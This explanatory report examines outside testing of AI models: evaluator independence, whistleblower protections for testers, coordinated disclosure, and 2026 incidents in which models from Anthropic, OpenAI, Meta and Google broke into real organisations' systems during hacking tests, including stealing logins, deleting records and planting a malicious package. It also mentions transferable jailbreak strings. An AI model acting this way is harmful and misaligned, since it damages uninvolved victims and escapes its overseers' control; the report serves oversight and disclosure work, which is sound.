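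A company could probably keep that promise under any of the four arrangements, including one that let it block the whole report. OpenAI's Sam Altman had gone further in September by promising outside evaluators "employee-like access". Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's programme plausibly satisfied the accord but not Altman's promise. Transluce said the access it had in its own part of the programme was not comparable to an employee's.

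The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard that covers the minimum conditions under which evaluators should operate. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. If other assessors do the same, readers will be able to compare reports without searching the footnotes for who approved what. In METR's GPT-5.6 Sol report, for example, the warning that OpenAI could have blocked some conclusions was in a footnote. A company may also be less willing to demand a veto if every report has to mention it in the same place, though documenting conditions doesn't by itself improve them.

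### When the company chooses its assessors

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and experts told Reuters that this made them doubt the reviewers' independence. A company that wanted a favorable review could pick a friendly reviewer and give it complete freedom to publish.

The assessors chosen so far don't seem lenient. METR, which Anthropic had invited to do the work, wrote that Anthropic's public report understated how fast the company's research was speeding up. Anthropic may have been fairly comfortable with the main findings, since McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Even so, METR's criticism is the best evidence that publication rights can matter when the company has picked the assessor.

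Financial ties are another concern. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although developers give it free use of their models, which it also uses for other research. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and office space. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least a billion dollars to developing new safeguards together. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may be large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but that commitment gives it an obvious reason to soften any criticism.

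Companies also choose what outside assessors examine. OpenAI decided which training run METR would examine, and Mowshowitz pointed out that none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Even an assessor with full rights to publish can therefore have nothing to report on the most important subject. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed argued that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things.

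A lack of time also limits what assessors can find, even if they are free to publish. Outside researchers had six days on site in total to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work one of the researchers described as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

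Announcing an assessment in advance is a simple protection because readers will notice if the promised report never appears. Apollo and Transluce both published their plans and terms at the start. In METR's four-company project, by contrast, a participant could leave without the public knowing. Transluce also plans to publish a list of refused requests, which would let readers see which questions the company preferred to avoid.

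Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose its examiners or dismiss them after an unfavorable report. Some critics quoted by Tom's Hardware compare the arrangement to conflicts of interest in accounting and think only state regulation would solve the problem. If a regulator appointed the evaluators, or at least had to approve their replacement, they would face much less pressure to stay on good terms with the company. Until then, it will be worth watching whether Anthropic and OpenAI invite the same people back after a report they dislike.

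## Whether whistleblower law protects outside testers

A tester who can't get a developer's permission to publish a finding may still want to report it to a regulator. Whistleblower laws protect some people who do this, but legislators wrote most of them for employees, and an outside tester usually doesn't work for the developer. An unpaid tester has almost no protection against losing access to the model in California, but would have considerable protection in the European Union if the danger is also a breach of EU law.

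The main ways a developer can respond to a tester's report are to sue the tester for breaking an NDA or revealing a trade secret, or to end the tester's access. Some laws block only the lawsuit. Others forbid retaliation (punishing someone for making a report), but they usually apply only to the person's employer.

| Law | Whom it covers | What they may report | To whom | Protection or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
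| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53's transparency rules | State attorney general, federal authorities, some people inside the company | Damages, court orders, lawyers' fees |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees | Breaches of law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Damages, court orders; penalty of up to $10,000 |
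| New York Labor Law, section 740, which backs up the RAISE Act | Employees and individual contractors | Breaches of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Supervisors, public bodies | Reinstatement, lost pay, court orders |
| US trade-secret immunity, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Any individual | Suspected breaches of law | Government officials or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal | Immunity from trade-secret claims; nothing for lost access |
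| US securities Rule 21F-17 | Any individual | Possible breaches of securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The SEC can penalise anyone who obstructs the report; nothing for lost access |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, the self-employed, volunteers, contractors' staff | Breaches of certain EU laws, including the AI Act | The organisation, an authority, sometimes the public | Immunity from NDA claims; compensation |
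| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Workers, including agency staff and some contractors | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety | Employer, lawyer, listed regulators; others under stricter conditions | Compensation; secrecy clauses are void |
| Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law; failures to respond to serious dangers; security lapses | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

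### How California left out testers

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports certain dangers, or using a contract to prevent the report. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines covered employees by their work on critical safety incidents. Such incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

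The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger results from a "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also arise in one of a few ways, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

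Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not meet the threshold, and that a risk of hundreds of deaths might not count if they happened in separate incidents. A cyberattack that a human directs a model to carry out would not count either, however large.

San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the law mostly protects people only after harm has occurred. The law's text is broader, because it lets a covered employee report a foreseeable risk. But the employee still has to judge whether the harm could be large enough to qualify, which is hard for a new kind of danger.

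The enacted law doesn't mention contractors or volunteers, but the March 2025 draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defined "employee" to include contractors and "unpaid advisors" who helped to assess or manage critical harm. That definition would probably have covered Labenz, who worked without pay. Lawmakers narrowed the definition in early September, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the removal of contractors among the bill's changes.

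Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies were worried about insiders revealing proprietary information. Gandhi argued that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly. That argument is weaker because SB 53 doesn't protect leaks to the press. It protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, and the state doesn't have to release covered employees' reports under its public records law. Adding a few dozen testers would probably have put few trade secrets at risk. An expert panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting contractors and third parties too.

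The Institute for Law & AI concludes that SB 53 doesn't protect evaluation providers from retaliation. The law's definition of a covered employee doesn't state that the person must work for the developer, so an employee of METR who is responsible for assessing these risks could literally fit it. A court would probably reject that reading, since lawmakers deliberately removed contractors and the law's other rules are written as if the developer employs the person.

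A paid expert who works alone may have a better argument for being covered. California's labour law generally presumes that people who work for pay are employees unless the hiring company can show that they are independent. The company must show, among other things, that the work falls outside its usual business, and testing models is arguably part of an AI developer's usual business. But the law has exceptions for many professional services. The Institute for Law & AI thinks contractors who work full time for one company on long contracts could try this argument. A red-teamer hired for 40 hours does not fit that description.

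An employee who does qualify has a fairly strong claim. The employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues. The state's own penalty for retaliation, a $10,000 fine, is much weaker. SB 53 defines large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine is less than 0.002% of a year's revenue for them.

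California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5, covers employees in every industry, but only when they report a suspected breach of law. SB 53 expanded what employees can report under this statute by creating new legal duties for AI companies. A large developer must now follow its own published safety framework and must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company promised in its framework to test a model for biological dangers before release and then skipped the test, any of its employees could report that.

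SB 53 also requires California's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from members of the public. Outside testers can use this channel, but the law doesn't protect them from retaliation if they do. The office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. A dangerous answer in a test would rarely count as a critical safety incident, since most of the incidents listed in the law involve actual harm.

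### New York's older and broader law

New York's RAISE Act, a law on powerful AI models signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the state relies on its existing whistleblower law to protect AI companies' employees.

That older law, section 740 of the Labor Law, probably gives paid red-teamers the best protection in the United States. It covers individuals who work as independent contractors, and it protects them when they report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger breaks no law. The Institute for Law & AI notes that significant harm to a single person can be enough. Workers must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, but there are exceptions, including for imminent and serious danger.

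An unpaid tester would struggle to qualify, because the law defines employees as people who work for wages or other remuneration. An evaluator's employee has a different problem, because the law protects reports about the practices of "the employer". If a METR employee told a public body about a danger at OpenAI or Anthropic, the report would concern the practices of a company that doesn't employ them.

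### Two federal limits on secrecy

The trade-secret immunity in 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) covers any individual, including employees, contractors and unpaid testers. Congress added it in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The disclosure can be indirect, so a tester could ask a lawyer to pass the evidence to an official.

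Testers may show confidential material to a lawyer without breaking trade-secret law if they suspect illegal conduct and want to report it. They have no such immunity if they only want advice about a model that frightens them.

The immunity also covers only trade-secret law, so a developer could still sue for breach of contract. However, a court might refuse to enforce an NDA against someone who reported a crime. The statute requires employers to mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. An employer that leaves it out can't claim extra damages or lawyers' fees if it sues that person under the federal trade-secret law.

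Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce an NDA. The rule also protects people who aren't employees. In January 2024, the SEC fined J.P. Morgan's brokerage business $18 million over agreements with clients that let them answer the SEC's questions but not contact it themselves.

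If a developer tells investors that its monitoring catches every attempt by its AI agents to hide their actions, but an outside tester has seen it miss 30 of 100 attempts, the tester may tell the SEC even if the NDA forbids it. If the company has told investors nothing about its monitoring, the same failures may have nothing to do with securities law. The SEC rule that allows this reporting will probably matter more as AI companies sell shares to the public, because they will have to tell investors more about their risks. But the rule doesn't require a developer to restore the tester's access, and the law behind it protects only employees from retaliation.

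Staff at CAISI, the US government's testing institute, are better protected. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of substantial and specific dangers, but only by government employees. A CAISI scientist could therefore report a dangerous model even if it breaks no law. The safest recipient would be an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct inside government, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it risky for federal staff to disclose company secrets more widely.

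### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

In 2024, a dispute over what OpenAI's departing employees could say drew attention to these gaps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left the company that year, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI. Sayidali and colleagues write that the refusal put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. William Saunders, another former researcher, told a Senate hearing that people who didn't sign would lose all their equity, and that those who did couldn't tell anyone about the agreement.

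An NDA stops a former employee from revealing how a model works, but a non-disparagement agreement could also stop them from criticising the company using public facts. After press coverage in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take away vested equity, and it released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements in most cases.

In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed.

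The following month, a complaint to the SEC by OpenAI whistleblowers became public. They alleged that the company's agreements required employees to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to whistleblower rewards. If so, the agreements would probably have violated Rule 21F-17. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures. The SEC doesn't appear to have announced any penalty.

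The changes that followed helped employees much more than outside testers. OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement terms, and SB 53 now bars contracts that stop covered employees from reporting catastrophic risks. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Senator Chuck Grassley's office, cites alleged restrictive severance agreements and NDAs as a reason for a federal law. OpenAI's published contract excerpts contain no exception for an outside tester who contacts a regulator unprompted.

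### The bill in Congress

Senator Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties, but Congress hasn't passed it. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Grassley tried to speed the bill through in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November.

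Sayidali and colleagues call the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* the strongest proposal so far, mainly because it covers dangers that break no law. One of them, Koch, has an interest in the subject, having helped to found the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). They write that a nearly identical amendment, introduced to the annual defence bill in June 2026, extends the protection to contractors. But the Act already names independent contractors, including former ones.

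The bill could leave some testers unprotected because it defines an employer as anyone who pays "any compensation" in exchange for a person's work. It would cover a red-teamer who earns $100 an hour from OpenAI, but not an unpaid one, unless a court accepted something like free use of a model as compensation. METR pays its own staff, so METR is their employer, and the bill would not stop OpenAI or Anthropic from ending their access.

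Another limit is that the bill covers a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, rather than the danger itself. A tester who went to a regulator an hour after finding a problem might have trouble showing that the company had failed to respond. Telling the company first and keeping a record of its reply would be safer.

The bill would protect people who report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress or a supervisor, but not those who go to an outside adviser or the press. Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor and could go to court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. No contract could waive these rights or force the person into private arbitration first.

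Congress has little time left, because bills that haven't passed will lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the Senate's defence bill stalled in July, when a vote to begin debate failed. Members were still trying to add export controls to the year-end version in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so it might still include the whistleblower amendment. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and since they were among the whistleblower bill's sponsors, its supporters could introduce it again.

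A House proposal described in Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* would create whistleblower protections and override state laws on model development for three years. The proposal later became several bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that in September the bill on powerful models was still waiting for a committee hearing, and that it would replace California's and New York's frontier safety laws with federal rules. Testers would lose little if SB 53's whistleblower rules disappeared, but employees could lose a good deal if the federal version were weaker.

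### Europe's wider definition of a whistleblower

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including the self-employed, volunteers, unpaid trainees and people who work under the supervision of contractors and suppliers. It also covers breaches at another organisation that the person was in contact with through work, which is how an evaluator's employee usually learns about a developer.

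The Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, under Article 87 of that act. A tester can report to a national authority or to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models and has an anonymous online reporting channel. The tester doesn't have to tell the company first. Going public is riskier, because the Directive protects it mainly when an authority has failed to act in time, when there is an imminent danger to the public, or when a report to the authority would probably lead to retaliation or be useless.

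People who report under these rules don't break an NDA if they had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The Directive also treats disclosing trade secrets in such a report as lawful, and contracts can't waive these rights.

The Directive's weakness is that it covers breaches of law rather than dangers. It also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules, and the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", so a serious danger will often point to a breach. But the act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so the Directive may not protect a tester who reports a frightening result from a model the company never intends to release.

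Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who report that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if nobody has broken the law, provided they reasonably believe the report is in the public interest. They can also tell a lawyer in order to get advice. Any contract term that would stop a protected report is void.

The British act generally doesn't cover volunteers or the genuinely self-employed. It protects an evaluator's employees from retaliation by the evaluator, but usually not by the developer. The act does treat some agency staff as workers of the business where they are placed, and embedded assessors could try a similar argument if the developer largely sets the terms of their work.

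### When the danger is legal and the punishment is lost access

Sayidali and colleagues give the example of the OpenAI model that got out of a cybersecurity test in 2026 and reached Hugging Face's systems. If an employee had foreseen this and warned a government body beforehand, American law might not have protected them, because running a risky test may not have been illegal. An outside tester with the same worry would have had an even weaker claim.

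Legislators could fix this by protecting reports of serious danger, as New York and Britain already do. US federal employees have worked under a "substantial and specific danger" standard for decades, and a confidential report to a regulator does fairly little harm if it turns out to be wrong. Both points weaken the objection a company might raise, that "danger" is vaguer than "breach of law" and would encourage weak complaints.

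Lost access is harder to fix, because employment law measures harm mostly in jobs and pay. If a company hired a red-teamer for 40 hours at $100 an hour and removed them after 10, the lost pay would be $3,000, and double back pay under the federal bill would be only $6,000. An unpaid tester would get no back pay. METR would lose no fee either, but it can't do much of its work without access to non-public models.

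A court could order the developer to restore access, which would be worth much more to most testers, but the company might have released the model by then. A developer can also let an agreement run out and choose another evaluator, and its reason would be hard to prove. OpenAI staff raised renewal with Labenz when he was helping METR. A useful law would therefore have to cover refusals to renew as well as removals, while still letting developers drop testers who leak secrets or do poor work.

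### The same danger in California and in the EU

Suppose an unreleased model gives novices usable instructions for growing a dangerous virus. Its developer, a large company, promised in its published safety framework to have strong safeguards in place before releasing any model with that ability. It plans to launch the model in two weeks anyway, with a filter that testers have already bypassed. An unpaid virologist and an employee of a testing nonprofit both know this and have signed NDAs. Each sends the evidence to a regulator in confidence. The developer finds out and ends their access.

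In California, the virologist writes to the attorney general. SB 53 and the general whistleblower statute protect only employees, so the virologist cannot use either to sue over the lost access. The federal trade-secret immunity should apply, because a large developer that ignores its own framework is breaking SB 53. The developer could still sue for breach of contract, and the virologist would then depend on the court refusing to enforce the NDA.

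The nonprofit's employee has the same immunity and a little more protection, because section 1102.5 bars the nonprofit from firing the employee for reporting a suspected breach of law. But the developer isn't the employer, so it can respond to a report by cutting off access for both the employee and the nonprofit. That risk gives the nonprofit a reason to discourage its staff from reporting.

In the EU, the virologist writes to the AI Office. The Directive explicitly covers volunteers, so an unpaid tester can still be protected. The developer hasn't released the model yet, but the Directive also covers breaches that are very likely to happen, and a launch date two weeks away is good evidence that this one is. The virologist should send only what is needed to show the breach, probably a few transcripts and the framework, because sending every confidential file could put the protection at risk.

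The Directive defines retaliation as any work-related act or omission that is prompted by the report and causes unjustified harm. Ending a tester's access seems to fit this definition. Once the virologist shows that she lost access after the report and was harmed by it, the developer has to prove that it had a good reason unrelated to the report.

The Directive gives the nonprofit's employee the same protection. It also protects organisations that the whistleblower works for, so the developer couldn't lawfully punish the nonprofit for its employee's report. This is probably the biggest difference from California law.

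Both testers have the strongest case if they work in an EU country for a developer with a business there. A Californian who tests a Californian company's model can write to the AI Office, but may not find a European court that can order the company to restore access. If the developer had made no promise in its framework and had no plans to release the model, both testers would find it much harder to identify a breach of either place's law.

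### Company channels for raising concerns

SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks internally, but it doesn't require them to open this channel to outsiders. The company must send the employee monthly updates and share the reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except with anyone accused in a report. Such a channel would have helped Labenz, who had to ask friends to find him a director.

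OpenAI says its published *Raising Concerns Policy* protects employees' right to make protected disclosures. The published excerpts from its testers' contracts don't direct testers to that policy. Transluce's own agreement lets it raise concerns with a board committee.

In the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to maintain a process for staff to report breaches of the policy anonymously. It also promised not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage employees, job candidates or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Neither promise mentions outside testers.

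Google's code of conduct applies to Google DeepMind. Google expects temporary staff, vendors and independent contractors to follow the code, and forbids retaliation against workers who report a breach of it. A paid contractor who tests a model could reasonably rely on that protection, but it is less clear whether an unpaid expert or an evaluator's employee could. The protection is also for reporting breaches of the code, and a model can be dangerous without anyone having breached it.

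Before they start, testers at any of these companies should therefore ask for a named person they can take concerns to, a way to reach the board, and a promise that they won't lose access for using either, all in writing. A contract can give an unpaid tester protection that California's statutes don't, and a developer that already offers such a channel to its employees could extend it to testers with little effort.

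## Telling other companies, governments and victims about a finding

Some findings matter to people who have no contract with the tester. A trick that gets past one model's safeguards may also work on a competitor's model. An AI agent can stray out of a test and break into a stranger's computers. If a model could help someone grow a dangerous virus, the government may need to act, for example by tightening control of laboratory supplies. But OpenAI's published contract excerpts contain no exception for warning other companies, victims or governments.

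### Coordinated disclosure in software security

Security researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. They usually follow coordinated disclosure, which works like this:

1. The finder writes privately to the company that makes the software, with enough detail for it to reproduce the flaw.
2. The company confirms the flaw and judges how serious it is.
3. The two sides agree when to publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives companies 90 days to release a fix.
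4. If several companies' products share the flaw, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can tell all of them.
5. The company releases a fix, and one or both sides publish a description so that users know to install it.
6. If the company does nothing, the finder publishes when the deadline passes.

A disclosure deadline gives a company a reason to act, because the flaw will become public whether or not the company fixes it. OpenAI's 2023 disclosure policy did not give researchers this leverage, because its 90-day period was only a target.

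### Why AI flaws are harder to disclose

Models that different companies built separately can share a weakness. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used openly available models to develop strings of text that also got ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude to answer harmful requests. A tester who tells only one developer about such a weakness leaves the other companies' users exposed. But developers are especially reluctant to let their testers talk to competitors.

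Fixes for AI models are also less complete than fixes for ordinary software, where a programmer can often correct the faulty lines of code. A developer that trains a model to refuse one harmful prompt may find that a reworded version still works, as happened with the phishing prompt that Labenz reported to OpenAI. Developers also can't fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

A researcher who finds a software flaw can wait to publish until it is fixed, when a description does much less harm. Choosing a publication date is harder for a tester of AI models, because a description of how to get around a model's safeguards may stay useful to criminals for years, and a tester who waits for a complete fix may never publish. One compromise is to publish how often the safeguards failed and give the prompts only to developers and trusted researchers.

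### Safe harbours and shared flaw reports

Researchers who test released models may also fear being punished for it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. Companies could sue people who broke the terms or suspend their accounts. Some researchers had already lost their accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

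Under the proposal, companies would make two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed the company's disclosure rules, and a technical one would protect their accounts from suspension. To stop companies from favouring friendly researchers, Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or nonprofits decide who qualified, or giving suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

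They also said that uncertainty led some researchers to share sensitive findings only with close contacts, and gave others an incentive to study milder problems that were less likely to get them into trouble. This evidence came from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour was. The proposal covered only released models and would not have helped a tester like Labenz.

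*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws. It also proposed that each developer run a programme that accepts reports of many kinds of flaw and gives researchers legal protection, and that a shared centre pass each report to every company it might affect. A researcher could then send one report instead of guessing which other models had the same weakness. The centre would hold a large collection of working attacks, so it would need very good security.

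Companies have adopted parts of this. OpenAI's safe harbour for security research is older than both papers. In 2025 OpenAI offered a reward to outsiders who could get past GPT-5's biological safeguards, but participants had to apply and sign an NDA, so a winner could not have warned a competitor with the same weakness. Anthropic lets partners share the flaws they find using Mythos, which helps the makers of other software, but this permission doesn't cover flaws in Mythos itself. No centre yet appears to take outside researchers' reports and pass them to all the large developers.

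### The break-ins during Irregular's tests

Irregular, a security company, tests how well AI models can hack before developers release them. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during its tests. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a practice network and find hidden information. Anthropic and OpenAI had told their models that they had no internet access, but Irregular's test environment was connected to it by mistake. The name of one made-up target also matched a real web domain, and models from several developers attacked the real site.

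Neither Irregular nor its customers noticed at the time. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and five days later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible, according to Lawfare. The break-in happened during one of OpenAI's internal tests and did not involve Irregular, but it prompted Anthropic to check its own records.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching 141,006 test runs on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By Friday it had found three break-ins. On Monday it told Irregular and tried to contact the three victims. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic published its account on 30 July, while still trying to reach the third.

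Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular told all the developers involved in late July. The developers went public at very different times.

| Developer | When the break-ins happened | How the developer learned | How the victims learned | When the public learned |
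|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From January 2026 | Its own search of test records | Anthropic began contacting them on 27 July | 30 July; a fourth break-in in September |
| OpenAI | No date given | From Irregular, 29 July | OpenAI says they were told, but not when or by whom | 4 August |
| Meta | No date given | From Irregular, late July | No details given | 5 August, after a press report |
| Google | May 2026 | From Irregular, late July | Google says it made sure they knew, but not when | 18 September, after a press report |

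The early accounts were incomplete. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had taken login details from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In September, it added that the model had deleted records. It withdrew its earlier claim that the models had simply believed they were in a simulation, and concluded that they had ignored evidence to the contrary. While assembling records for METR to review, it had also found the fourth break-in, which its first search had missed.

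Victims need to hear about a break-in before anyone has finished analyzing why the model did it. A company can change its passwords as soon as it learns that someone has them. Many places also require companies to tell customers whose personal data has leaked, which a company can't do until it knows about the leak.

Victims can be hard to identify. Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package on PyPI, a public software library, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, which Anthropic counted among its three victims. In July Anthropic also wrote that it had told PyPI, but it did not mention the owners of the other 14 systems. In September it wrote that it had notified all affected parties, but it did not say whether they included those owners.

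### Did client confidentiality slow the warning?

Confidentiality doesn't seem to have delayed the warnings between companies much. Irregular's contracts aren't public, but it told OpenAI within two days of hearing from Anthropic. It could have done so without revealing anything about Claude, because the basic warning was that Irregular's own test environment was connected to the internet and that customers should check what their models had done.

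Victims learned of the break-ins late mainly because nobody was looking for them. Anthropic's earliest known break-in happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August. The three it reported first date from April or later, and after finding them it took only a weekend to start contacting the victims. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the break-ins occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that ordinary monitoring tools flag nearly everything in a hacking test as suspicious. That makes the delay easier to understand, although checking whether the machines could reach the internet would have been much simpler than reading the logs.

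Irregular's deference to its clients probably delayed public knowledge of the full extent of the incidents. In early August, a reporter asked the company whether customers other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been affected. According to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, it replied that its investigation was continuing and it could not go into further details. Irregular later said it had already told Google by then.

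Later that month Irregular published its own account of the incidents, writing that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers" out of respect for their processes. But Google did not confirm its case until 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it. Irregular either did not count Google as a relevant customer or was wrong that all of them had commented. It is unclear whether Irregular's contract with Google required silence or Irregular chose to leave the announcement to Google.

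*Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google felt the break-ins did not require public disclosure. Google's best argument is that it had already told the people who most needed to know. The company says it informed the victims and authorities, and that the model stopped in all three cases.

People other than the victims can also use information about a finding. Anthropic searched its records only because OpenAI had published what its models did to Hugging Face, and that search led to the warnings to OpenAI, Meta and Google. METR also scanned its own tests and reported at the end of August that it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties. If Hugging Face and OpenAI had settled the matter privately, Irregular might have kept running tests on the open internet.

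Separate announcements also made it harder to understand what had gone wrong. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the incidents at four companies came from one faulty test environment and so were about managing suppliers, whereas independent losses of control would have been about what models can do. The shared cause is important, but Anthropic's September findings show that the models' behaviour also contributed to the problem.

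The number of break-ins is still uncertain. Irregular traced the issue to a single test scenario and argued that its customers' disclosures did not describe separate incidents. But Anthropic wrote that each of its first three break-ins involved a different scenario. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that incidents with a shared cause are still separate. He also pointed out that outsiders couldn't check anything in Irregular's account, which gave no total and no dates for the company's actions.

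Meta's case shows how much disclosure can depend on the press. Mann first reported the incident in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing an unnamed source who said the model had changed the victim's internal systems. Meta's statement, quoted by Willison, confirmed that the model had exploited a weakness at another company but did not mention any changes. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) then questioned whether Meta had adequate safeguards for testing models with reduced protections.

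### Writing the warning into the contract

A tester that serves several developers should know before a test begins whom it may warn. A commentary in SC Media proposes that contracts require a tester to notify every customer whose tests used a faulty environment, even if the fault was found during another customer's test. The tester would keep a dated record of each run, including its network settings and the version of the environment, so that it could quickly identify the affected customers. It can do all this without revealing one customer's secrets to another.

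The proposal is about customers, but victims need a similar clause. It could let the tester tell a victim what was accessed, when, and how to stop further harm, without naming the model. Developers might want a few hours to check the facts first, but they would have little justification for blocking the disclosure, since the victim never agreed to take part in the test.

Irregular suggests that companies agree in advance how to share transcripts and other evidence. It has cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI promised in August to set clearer rules for reporting incidents during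 outside tests.

### Government testers

Government institutes have handled their findings in very different ways. CAISI came closest to ordinary coordinated disclosure in its work on ChatGPT Agent. It reported its attack to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The attack relied partly on traditional software flaws, which are easier to repair than a model's tendency to answer harmful questions. The public later read about the attack in OpenAI's account.

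The UK AI Security Institute had to report on one of its own tests that went wrong. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the problem within about an hour. The institute had run a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, and it counted 19 unauthorised actions by agents against real people and organisations, spread across 10 of the runs. Unlike Irregular, the institute had deliberately connected the models to the internet, but it had not told them clearly how they could use it.

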